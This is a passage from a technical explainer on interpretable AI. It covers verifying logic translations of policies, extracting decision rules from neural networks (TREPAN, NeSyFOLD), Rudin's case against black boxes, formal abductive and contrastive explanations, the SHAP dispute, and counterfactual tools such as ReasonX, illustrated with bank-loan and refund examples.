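Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how well such checks work. In one test, they paired 2,000 long English sentences with formulas, half of which contained a single planted error. A round trip from formula to English and back accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas. On shorter sentences from ProofWriter, a similar round trip accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but caught only 22.0% of the faulty ones. Asking a model directly whether a formula was right also worked poorly. On the long sentences, the best model accepted 98.8% of the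 correct formulas and caught 49.9% of the faulty ones. The models asked were all small open ones, so a leading model may well do better.

The shop can test the translation by running returns with known answers through the solver. Ana's return is a good test case because the two readings of the policy give different answers for it, whereas an item delivered on the day of purchase would get the same answer under both. Wrong formulas often produce right answers, as Brunello and colleagues stress, so passing the tests rules out only the errors that someone thought to test for.

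Expert review can catch errors that nobody thought to test for, but it is slow, and experts make mistakes. Experts wrote the formulas in FOLIO, and a theorem prover checked that they gave the expected answers, but several later studies found errors in them. Some sentences also have more than one correct translation, and an expert who sees one reading may not notice the others. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences allowed several legitimate readings.

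Two models can also translate the policy independently, and a solver can then test whether their formulas are equivalent. Agreement is weak evidence that the translation is correct if both models learned from similar text and misread the policy in the same way. Brunello and colleagues report that models from different families tend to make different errors, which is a reason to mix them. The solver can compare the formulas only if both models use the same list of symbols, but a vague symbol on that list will mislead both models.

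Clark and Katz get their second translation from a hand-written grammar of English. Their program lists the readings that the grammar allows and accepts a formula only if it is equivalent to one of them. It made no mistakes on the 2,000 long sentences, but it often gives no result. When they let a solver answer only if every sentence of a problem had passed, all its answers were right, but it answered just 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions and 70.2% of those in RuleTaker, a similar test set. The grammar also allows readings that people rarely intend, so the program accepted "no A is P" as a translation of some sentences of the form "Some A is not P". The researchers had adapted it to each test set's conventions, so it would probably work less well on a real contract.

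Two translations are more useful when they disagree than when they agree, because the solver can produce a case where they differ. For the shop, this could be an item bought 35 days ago and delivered 26 days ago. The person who wrote the policy can decide that case without reading any logic. The answer shows which formula is wrong and gives the shop another test case.

### A record with labelled parts

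Even a well-checked pipeline mixes steps that a program can verify with steps that depend on a model's judgement. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes a record that separates the two kinds of step. The setting is quality control in drug manufacturing, where a contaminated batch triggers a fixed sequence of investigation, correction and approval.

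Rombach and colleagues expect an auditor to ask why the system carried out a step when it did, what evidence the language model considered and how it reached its judgement, and whether the result met the formal requirements. The auditor can answer the first question from the process rules and the last from a log of automatic checks. For the second, the auditor has only the model's own account, which may not match its computation. The researchers want the record to show which parts the system's structure guarantees and which are the model's best effort.

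For Ana's refund, such a record could look like this:

| Entry | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on 10 March, return on 5 April | Shop's database | Recorded fact |
| The headset is unopened | Model's reading of the warehouse note | Model's judgement |
| The refund rule as a formula | Model's translation, approved by the policy's owner | Reviewed, not proved |
| A refund is due | Solver's derivation | Guaranteed if the entries above are correct |
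| Why the model read the note as "unopened" | Model's written reasoning | Model's own account |

The labels show a reviewer where to look first. If the shop finds the headset's seal broken, the reviewer needs to recheck the warehouse note but not the derivation. Yang's example of a refund agent also exposes the refund amount as a separate value, so that a person or a program can correct it before the shop pays.

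Rombach and colleagues present a research agenda and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the whole design to be practical. They also describe a trade-off that better engineering may not remove. A program can easily verify that a severity rating is "minor", "major" or "critical", but this catches few mistakes. The most important check in their setting is whether a proposed correction deals with the real cause of the contamination, and no formal method can settle that.

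## Extracting rules from a trained network

A bank that has bought a credit-scoring network from a supplier can't add a concept bottleneck or a solver to it. The bank can send the network an application and get back "approve" or "refuse", but the contract may forbid retraining, and the supplier may keep the weights secret. If the bank wants rules, it has to extract them from the network without changing it.

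The "pedagogical" route treats the network as a black box. A program sends it many inputs, collects the outputs and fits a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates them. The "decompositional" route learns rules over the values of the network's internal units. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses these names, which come from a 1995 survey. Unless the supplier gives the bank access to the internal units, the bank can use only the pedagogical route.

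### Querying the network

The classic black-box method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It grows a decision tree from the top down, querying the network along the way.

TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and labels each one with the network's decision. In the bank example, it would ignore whether customers repaid their loans, because the tree has to imitate the network, including its mistakes.

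TREPAN then chooses the splits. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data as it works downwards. If 1,000 applications pass through four splits, only about 60 may be left for choosing the next one. TREPAN adds to them by generating artificial cases. On a branch for people who earn less than $30,000 and have been in their job for under a year, it generates applicants who meet both conditions, draws their other details at random from the values in the training data, and runs them through the network to get its decisions. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik used at least 1,000 real or generated cases to choose each split.

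A split in a TREPAN tree can combine several conditions, for example "at least two of low income, new job and missed payment". An ordinary tree would need several splits for this. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as they help separate approvals from refusals.

To decide which branch to extend next, it scores each open node *n* by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

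Reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases in which the tree already agrees with the network. A node with 40% of the cases and 95% agreement scores 0.02, while one with 10% of the cases and 70% agreement scores 0.03, so TREPAN works on the smaller node first.

TREPAN ends a branch when it is very likely that nearly all cases there get the same decision. In the experiments, this meant a probability above 95% that the most common decision covered at least 95% of them. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

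They tested TREPAN on four data sets and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy (splits) | TREPAN accuracy (splits) | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% (17.5) | 81.8% (11.8) | 94.1% |
| Promoters (switches for genes) in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% (11.2) | 87.6% (9.2) | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% (155.0) | 91.4% (10.0) | 92.4% |
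| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% (20.1) | 90.8% (11.2) | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. They also had fewer splits, but each split could contain several conditions. The tree for protein-coding regions had 36 conditions across its ten splits, still far fewer than C4.5's 155. The networks had at most 40 hidden units, which is tiny by today's standards, so these fidelity figures may not carry over to larger networks.

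The promoter results show that accuracy and fidelity differ. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the cases. Since there were only two possible answers, one model was right each time they disagreed, and the gap in accuracy implies that the network was the correct one in about 9% of all cases and the tree in about 6%. In that 6%, the tree gave the correct answer but misrepresented what the network did.

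### What 94% fidelity can hide

Suppose the bank tests a tree on 1,000 past applications, and the tree agrees with the network on 940 of them. A fidelity of 94% sounds good, but the disagreements are very unevenly spread:

| | Tree refuses | Tree approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network refuses | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Network approves | 15 | 885 | 900 |

The tree reproduces 98% of the approvals but only 55% of the refusals. A tree that approved everyone would reach 90% fidelity without containing any rules. The people who ask for reasons are mostly those the bank has turned down, and the tree cannot explain the decision for 45 of every 100 refused applicants, because it would have approved them. The bank should therefore report fidelity separately for each decision and for any group of customers likely to ask for reasons.

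In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that even 90% fidelity is too low, because if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations or the network. This is a little too strong for a bank that can still query its network, because the bank can compare the tree's output with the network's for each applicant and withhold the tree's explanation whenever they differ. That would leave 45 refused applicants without an explanation, but the bank would avoid giving them a false one.

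Her second objection, that a surrogate can match the network's outputs for entirely different reasons, is harder to answer. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a tool that looks only at the other two. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does just that. Comparing outputs can't settle the question, however high the fidelity. (Methods that compute which inputs guarantee a decision analyse the network itself, so they don't have this problem.)

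### Reading a vision network's filters

A tree over raw pixels would be useless to a reader, so the second route is more promising for images. NeSyFOLD applies it to convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image to detect patterns. In the last filtering layer, some filters respond to whole objects, such as bathtubs.

For each image, a filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each place. NeSyFOLD condenses the grid to one number for overall strength, then turns that number into "on" or "off", which loses most of the information. The threshold for a filter is 0.6 times its average strength over the training images plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 8.8, so scores of 9 and 30 both count as "on".

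The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter. The rule-learning program FOLD-SE-M turns this table into rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". The program adds conditions to a rule so that the rule covers many images of one class and few of the others. If the rule still covers too many images from other classes, the program swaps the two groups and learns an exception the same way. One setting limits the ratio of wrong to right images a rule may cover, and another sets the minimum number of images a rule must cover.

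At first the rules identify filters only by number, as in "class 2 if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off". To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate it most and checks which objects lie in the regions where it responded. It identifies the objects from labels that people have assigned to every pixel. A rule might then be "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed". If a filter responds to cabinets and doors about equally, its name includes both. Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by eye and counted a name as correct if any one of its objects was visible, so longer and vaguer names scored better.

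The finished rules replace all the layers after the last filters, and the solver s(CASP) can print a justification for each classification. Padalkar and colleagues also tried retraining the network first so that only a few filters respond to each class. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary network's rules and the second for the rules after this retraining:

| Images | Original network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions in the rules |
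|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms and bedrooms | 97% | 92% / 92% | 93% / 93% | 28 / 12 |
| The same plus kitchens | 94% | 84% / 86% | 85% / 87% | 49 / 16 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 64% / 67% | 67% / 70% | 131 / 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 42% / 44% | 46% / 49% | 131 / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% / 85% | 75% / 85% | 418 / 99 |

The rules describe the network fairly well with two classes, but with ten, their predictions differ from the network's on more than half of the images, so an explanation based on them is probably wrong. Retraining the network makes the rules much shorter, but they then describe the retrained network and don't help explain the original.

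In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) push the filters towards "on" or "off" during training, so that rounding them loses less information. They report rule sets that are 53% smaller on average, with an accuracy gap of only 3% between the rules and the network.

### The extension to vision transformers

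This approach is harder to apply to vision transformers, which have overtaken convolutional networks in many image tasks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so no part of the network obviously detects one object. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) replace the network's final layer with 128 new units. Training pushes each unit towards 0 or 1, keeps most of them at 0, and makes images of the same class produce similar patterns. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over the units.

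The results look much better than NeSyFOLD's. On ten kinds of room, the system was 94% accurate with about ten rules, compared with 76% for the standard transformer. On the traffic signs, the system was 98% accurate with 43 rules, one percentage point below the standard transformer.

But there were 43 rules for 43 signs, one for each, and they contained only about 51 conditions in total. In many cases, then, a single unit must recognise the sign almost by itself, and the rule only reports that unit's output. Such rules are short because the reasoning happens inside the network. The gain in accuracy probably comes from the new training method rather than the rules, since the standard transformer was trained without that method.

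The unit names are also unreliable. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, the system learned three rules, which it tries in order. The first recognises a bedroom by the presence of a bed. The second recognises a bathroom by the absence of "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range", which is the name of a single unit. Padalkar and Gupta found that this unit responds to a mixture of things. They don't report how often the rules agree with the original transformer, so the system is better understood as a new classifier than as an explanation of the transformer.

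### Choosing what to extract

The bank has to decide whether it needs one tree for all applicants or a separate explanation for each. LIME explains each decision separately by fitting a simple linear model to the network's responses to small changes in one application. That model may be accurate for one applicant but not for others. An official who wants to know the bank's general policy needs the single tree, even if it matches the network's decisions on individual applicants less closely.

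A deep tree can explain individual decisions even when it is too large to be a useful summary. A full tree with four levels of splits has 15 splits, while one with ten levels has 1,023, too many to read from end to end. But each applicant's path through the larger tree has only ten steps.

The choice of sample cases is easy to overlook. TREPAN generates each detail of an applicant separately, so it can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The network will still give an answer for this impossible person, and the tree may use a split to reproduce that answer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that LIME and SHAP also often treat inputs as independent when they are not. It is safer to start from real applications and change a few details at a time. If refusals matter most, the bank should include many applications close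 to the line between approval and refusal. The bank should also test a tree fitted to last year's customers before trusting it on a new group, such as students.

Finally, the bank could replace the network with the tree. The tree's explanations would then be faithful because the tree would make the decisions, and the only remaining concern would be its accuracy. In Craven and Shavlik's figures for heart disease, this kind of replacement lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. For NeSyFOLD's traffic signs, it lowered accuracy by 23 points without retraining, a loss too large for carmakers to accept.

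### Rudin's case against the black box

Rudin would go further and advise the bank against starting with a black box. Her argument concerns high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment. She reasons that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the network and so make it unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An imperfect explanation also leaves the developers with two models to debug instead of one.

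She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous offences, she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

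Readable models can be more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Understanding the results let the team correct the data and some false assumptions, which improved performance much more.

The usual reply is that a readable model can't always match a black box's accuracy. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data support this only weakly. The network beat the C4.5 tree by 13.5 percentage points on only 13 meaningful features, but TREPAN then found a readable tree that closed most of the gap, so much of the difference was due to C4.5 rather than to trees in general. The census records in Perreault and colleagues' tests are stronger evidence, since a short set of rules scored five points below XGBoost.

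For images, whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on what counts as interpretable. Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Padalkar and Gupta's transformer has readable rules and high accuracy, but it relies on units that nobody can reliably name. Rudin grants that some fields may need a complete black box for high-stakes decisions, though she had not come across such a case.

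Her advice is a good default for a bank, whose data are mostly meaningful features. The bank has its own records of who repaid, so it can train a short rule list and compare it with the network it bought. If the two are about equally accurate, the bank has little reason to keep the network. Her argument is less useful to an outside auditor, who can't replace the network and may only be able to query it.

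### Signs that the extraction has failed

The most obvious sign is a rule set that nobody can read. Padalkar and colleagues cite experiments in which people found rule sets harder to interpret as they grew, and 418 conditions for traffic signs are far more than a reviewer can keep in mind. It helps to extract trees of several sizes and compare their fidelity. If a tree with 15 splits reproduces 60% of the refusals and one with 200 splits reproduces 90%, the network's behaviour probably has no short description in terms of these inputs, and presenting the small tree as the bank's policy would mislead people.

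Rules can also change from one run to the next. Over five runs on the traffic signs, NeSyFOLD's rules used an average of 206 filters, with a standard deviation of 28, and the number of conditions varied by 79. To find the cause, the bank can first extract two trees from the same network, using different random samples. If the two trees show different reasons for many of the same refusals, the extraction is unstable and the bank shouldn't quote either tree. If the trees agree, but the tree changes after the supplier retrains the network, the network's refusals may now depend on different factors, even if its accuracy has stayed the same.

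Stan and colleagues list surrogate drift as a typical problem with extracted rules. For example, the supplier updates the network in March, but the bank keeps explaining refusals with a tree from January. The explanations look as plausible as before, so the bank should record the network's version next to each one, as they recommend, and measure fidelity again after every update. If the supplier doesn't announce its updates, the bank can send the network the same few hundred applications every week. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, a changed decision on any of them means that the network has changed since the tree was fitted.

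## Computing which inputs guarantee a decision

A surrogate can agree with the bank's network on every test case and still mispredict the network's decision on the next applicant, because the bank can't test every possible case. If the supplier lets the bank see the network's weights, the bank can prove that some of an applicant's details guarantee the decision, whatever the other details are. A program translates the network into formulas, and a solver uses them to produce the proof. Researchers call this formal explanation.

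### Guarantees and changes

Suppose the bank's model is simple enough to write in one line:

$$\text{approve} \leftrightarrow \text{income} \land (\text{savings} \lor \text{guarantor})$$

Ben has an income, savings and a guarantor, so the model approves his loan. His income and savings are enough to guarantee approval, whether or not he has a guarantor. His income and guarantor are also enough, whether or not he has savings. Each pair is an abductive explanation of the approval.

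More precisely, let κ be the model, *v* the applicant's values and *X* a set of inputs. *X* is sufficient for the decision if

$$\forall x:\; \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\bigr) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that becomes insufficient if it loses any member. It is "smallest" only in this sense, so another abductive explanation of the same decision may have fewer members.

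A contrastive explanation is a set *Y* of inputs whose change can change the decision while all the others stay as they are:

$$\exists x:\; \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin Y\bigr) \land \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v)$$

Again, no member of *Y* may be superfluous. Ben would lose the loan if he lost his income, or if he lost both his savings and his guarantor. Clara has an income but neither of the other two, so the model refuses her:

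| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: income, savings, guarantor | Approve | {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} | {income} and {savings, guarantor} |
| Clara: income only | Refuse | {no savings, no guarantor} | {no savings} and {no guarantor} |

Clara's abductive explanation tells her that the model would refuse her at any income. Her contrastive explanations are more useful if she wants to apply again, since either savings or a guarantor would be enough. (This formal contrast is with any other decision, whereas in ordinary conversation the person asking picks the alternative.)

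The two columns contain the same information in different forms. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. The minimal sets that hit both {income} and {savings, guarantor} are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, which are Ben's two abductive explanations.

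An abductive explanation must share at least one input with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing only the inputs in the contrastive explanation could reverse the decision while every input in the abductive one stayed fixed, so the abductive one would not guarantee the decision. Conversely, every change that reverses the decision involves all the inputs of some contrastive explanation, so fixing at least one input from each contrastive explanation prevents every such change.

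Ignatiev and colleagues reached the result by studying contradictions. Ben's three facts contradict the claim that the model refuses him. A minimal group of facts that still contradicts the claim is an abductive explanation, and a minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive one. Raymond Reiter had established the hitting-set relationship in the 1980s in work on diagnosing faults, so researchers could adapt existing algorithms to find both kinds of explanation.

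### Freeing one input at a time

The standard procedure for finding an abductive explanation starts with every input fixed at the applicant's value. The program frees one input, so that it may take any value, and the solver checks whether the decision can now change. If it can't, the input stays free. If it can, the program fixes the input again and keeps it in the explanation. For Ben, the procedure might run like this:

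1. Free the savings. With the income and guarantor fixed, the model always approves, so the savings stay free.
2. Free the guarantor too. The solver finds a refused applicant with an income but no savings or guarantor, so the guarantor goes back in.
3. Free the income. An applicant without one gets no loan, so the income goes back in.

The result is {income, guarantor}. If the program frees the guarantor before the savings, the result is {income, savings}. In either case, one pass through the inputs is enough, because freeing more inputs only adds possible applicants and so can't make an input the program had to keep unnecessary later.

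The order therefore determines which explanation the user gets, and the right order depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose Ben's guarantor is his mother, who would like to be released. From "Your income and your savings guarantee the approval", Ben can conclude that he no longer needs her. From "Your income and your guarantor guarantee the approval", which is equally true, he might conclude that he still needs her. The program should first try to free the inputs that the user wants to do without.

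The bank could also pick an order that suits itself, but duality limits how much it can hide. One example is the woman whom a bank's model would have accepted as a man. If changing her gender alone reverses the decision, {gender} is a contrastive explanation. Every abductive explanation then contains gender, and no order can remove it. If gender matters only in combination with another input, as Ben's savings do, some orders will leave it out. An auditor should therefore check whether gender appears in any explanation.

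*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) treats the ability to list all the explanations of a decision as a hallmark of the formal approach. The list can be far too long to read. If a bank approved everyone who met at least ten of twenty conditions, the approval of an applicant who met all twenty would have 184,756 abductive explanations, one for each set of ten conditions.

One could instead ask for the explanation with the fewest inputs. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes how to find it by computing the smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations. This problem is NP-hard, but modern optimisation software can often solve it in practice. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for a neural network with *n* inputs, even getting within a factor of roughly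 √*n* of the smallest explanation size is computationally hard in the worst case.

### The dispute over SHAP scores

SHAP gives each input a score instead of selecting a set. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let *w*(*S*) be the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary. The score of input *i* is the average of

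$$w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)$$

over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs, where *S* contains the inputs revealed before *i*.

In 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Ignatiev's co-author Joao Marques-Silva published counterexamples to the use of these scores in explanation. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, by duality, such an input also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation.

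A small credit-card example shows the problem. Students get a limit of $1,000, whatever their income. Other customers get $4,000 if they have an income and nothing if they don't. Dana is a student without an income, so her limit is $1,000. Being a student guarantees it, which makes {student} the only abductive explanation and her income irrelevant. If all four kinds of customer are equally common, the average limit is $1,500, and the scores come out as follows:

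| Order | Change due to "student" | Change due to "no income" |
|---|---|---|
| "Student" first | $1,500 to $1,000: −$500 | $1,000 to $1,000: $0 |
| "No income" first | $500 to $1,000: +$500 | $1,500 to $500: −$1,000 |
| Average (the score) | $0 | −$500 |

The scores attribute the decision entirely to the irrelevant input and give zero to the input that determines it. If Dana took a job to raise her limit, the limit would still be $1,000.

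*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact scores can go wrong in this way, so the approximations that SHAP software uses aren't the cause. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four up, there is a model and a case where an irrelevant input gets a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs. The *Inadequacy* paper concludes that one should expect the scores to mislead decision makers.

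A defender of SHAP can reply that the score of −$500 correctly answers a different question. On average, learning that a customer has no income lowers her expected limit. An analyst who wants to know how information about income shifts predictions may well want this number, but Dana wants to know what would change her own limit, and the score doesn't tell her that.

The counterexamples also prove only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's results in their own experiments. Formal relevance is a crude measure, because an input counts as relevant even if it matters only for one very rare combination of values. SHAP's averaging can at least show that such an input has little effect.

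Another method keeps Shapley's averaging but gives a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Dana's student status then scores 1 and her income 0, while Ben's income scores 2/3 and his savings and guarantor 1/6 each. Irrelevant inputs always score 0 under this rule, but computing the scores requires proving which sets are sufficient, a computationally demanding step that SHAP avoids. Marques-Silva and Huang's objection shows that an ordinary SHAP score doesn't prove an input mattered to a particular decision, though the scores can still be useful as summaries of average effects.

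### From loan forms to images

For a neural network, the solver has to account for infinitely many combinations of input values at each step. Exact checks of this kind are NP-complete for common types of network, and the procedure needs one check for every input. Early formal work on neural networks dealt with networks that had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and distinguished between two handwritten digits.

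*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) extended the method to larger image networks. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, each free pixel could change by up to 5% of the brightness range. The explanations averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds each. For traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.5%, they averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds.

The order of deletion also mattered here. Wu and colleagues first freed the pixels that least affected the network's confidence. On the digits, a random order saved only 17 seconds and gave explanations of 294 pixels instead of 181.

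They compared the results with Anchors, a method from 2018 that looks for nearly sufficient sets by sampling. Anchors took only 13 seconds per digit, but its explanations were larger. When they replaced the supposedly unimportant parts of each image with parts of 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digit explanations held for all 1,000. This shows that Anchors was unreliable, but the test allowed much larger changes than VeriX's 5%, so it doesn't show how VeriX would have done.

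VeriX's explanation of a handwritten "2" included parts of the black background, because white strokes there could have turned the digit into a "0" or a "3". A map of bright pixels could miss these areas, and a person would probably point only to the strokes that are present.

If the solver can't decide a question, the program can keep the input and move on. The inputs it keeps still guarantee the decision, though some may be unnecessary. With a faster check that often gives no answer, the digit explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels and took 106 seconds.

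In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) save time by running most checks on a smaller network. Their program merges units that behave alike and, for each output, calculates an interval guaranteed to contain the original network's value. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the original network's decision can't change.

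In a toy example with three inputs and two classes, the network predicts class 2. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed, the merged network gives class 1 a score between 12 and 28 and class 2 a score between 31 and 59. The intervals don't overlap, so those two inputs are sufficient to guarantee the decision. With only input 3 fixed, the intervals are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the result is inconclusive. The program then splits some of the merged units and gets 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which shows that input 3 is sufficient by itself. If some input values change the merged network's decision, the program tests them on the original network before concluding that the decision can change.

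The average times per image were:

| Images | Checks on the full network | Checks with merged units | Anchors | Anchors' explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 25% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 0.1 seconds | 17% |

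Merging roughly halves the time, which helps but doesn't make new uses practical. A driver can't wait almost three hours to learn why the car misread a sign, although an accident investigator could. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that tools for verifying networks remain limited for state-of-the-art models. In 2026, researchers were still trying to speed up the individual checks. *Slice and Explain* (2026), for example, divides the range of possible inputs and uses bounds on the network's values to help the solver.

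This computation is more practical for the bank than for the carmaker, because a loan application with twenty inputs needs only twenty checks and a credit-scoring network can be small. Each check may be harder, though, because income can vary over its whole range, not just by 5%.

### Settling for a high probability

Guaranteed explanations are often long because they have to hold even in the rarest cases. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) discusses a weaker standard, under which the fixed inputs only have to produce the same decision with a probability of at least τ. If having savings and having a guarantor are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, Ben's income alone leads to approval with a probability of 3/4. {income} is therefore enough for τ = 0.75. This explanation is shorter, but it would be wrong for a quarter of the people with an income.

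The calculation is still hard under the weaker standard. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* cites proofs that finding even roughly the smallest such set is NP-hard for neural networks and decision trees. The main positive result it reports, by Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel in 2025, is that a relaxed version of the problem can be approximated quickly for linear models.

Simple deletion also loses its main advantage with probabilities, because fixing another input can lower a probability, though it can never break a guarantee. For an applicant who has an income and savings but no guarantor, fixing the income gives approval a probability of 3/4, while fixing both the income and the missing guarantor lowers it to 1/2. An input that the program had to keep earlier may therefore no longer be necessary at the end.

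The probability also depends on the assumed population of applicants. If nine out of ten people with an income also have savings, the probability for {income} is much higher than if only one in ten does. The explanation should therefore state the population as well as τ.

### Applicants who cannot exist

A guarantee covers every combination of values, including some that never occur. The solver may therefore keep an input in the explanation only because, without it, the decision could change for an impossible case, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier formal explanations for this, arguing that allowing any possible input is neither necessary nor realistic.

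One remedy is to limit how far the free inputs may vary. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives each input a lower and an upper bound, which rules out negative ages but not the 19-year-old. VeriX keeps all changes small, so its inputs stay close to a real image, but the limit is hard to choose. With a limit of 1%, none of the pixels in one handwritten "0" mattered, so the explanation was empty.

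Constraints that connect inputs are more precise. Suppose the bank registers a guarantor only for applicants with an income. If the solver is given this constraint, Ben's guarantor is enough to guarantee approval, because having one implies an income. His abductive explanations become {guarantor} and {income, savings}, and his contrastive ones become {income, guarantor} and {savings, guarantor}. {income} alone is no longer a contrastive explanation, because he cannot lose his income and keep the guarantor, but the duality still holds.

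Constraints usually make abductive explanations shorter, but this can also make them misleading. "You got the loan because you have a guarantor" leaves out that the bank requires an income. Having a guarantor also no longer guarantees the loan if a clerk registers one for someone without an income. The bank should record the constraints with the explanation and mention those that the customer may not know. This hardly works for images, because nobody can write down what makes a grid of pixels a possible street scene.

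### Answering "what if" under conditions

Clara learns from her contrastive explanations which inputs to change, but not by how much. If the model uses amounts of money, she will want to know how much she needs to save, and she may specify that her income can't change. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool for such questions. It works on a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate for another model.

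ReasonX turns each path through the tree into a set of linear inequalities, and the user writes her conditions in the same form. The program combines the two, discards any combination whose inequalities contradict each other, and returns the rest. It can also look for the answer closest to the applicant's current values.

State and colleagues' simplest example can be read as a loan decision. The decision tree refuses anyone whose income and savings add up to less than $50,000, and Clara has $20,000 of each. If her income stays the same, she needs at least $30,000 in savings to be approved. If she doesn't state her savings, the program can still compute that people with her income need at least $30,000 in savings.

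She can also ask about two models at once. Suppose the bank has trained a second tree that requires a sum of 6. Savings of at least $40,000 would satisfy both trees, but savings between $30,000 and $40,000 would satisfy only the first. State and colleagues found a small difference of this kind between two trees trained on different halves of a US census dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, a capital gain just above $5,095.50 changed the first tree's prediction, while the second required more than $5,119.

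The user can specify that age can only increase, or that race and sex must stay the same. On the census data, with race and sex fixed, ReasonX found the nearest answers in about 0.05 seconds, while DiCE, a tool that searches among generated examples, took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds. ReasonX's answers were also much closer to the original person, but it found one in only 96% of cases, while DiCE always found one.

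In that comparison, ReasonX analyzed a surrogate tree that matched the original model in 92% of cases. Its guarantees cover only the tree, so ReasonX can also test an answer on the original model by drawing 10,000 random cases that satisfy the answer and reporting how many get the guaranteed decision. The test draws each input independently within the allowed region, so it may include unlikely people unless the user's conditions exclude them.

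The tool works only on tabular data, and its demonstrations cover only decisions with two outcomes. State and colleagues haven't yet tested it with users. They also point out that the closest change isn't always the easiest. Clara might find a guarantor in a week but need years to save another $10,000, and the program accounts for this only if someone includes it in the measure of distance. The tool also can't guarantee that she will get the loan once she has saved the money, because the bank may be using a new model by then.

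## Identifying what a network's internal parts represent

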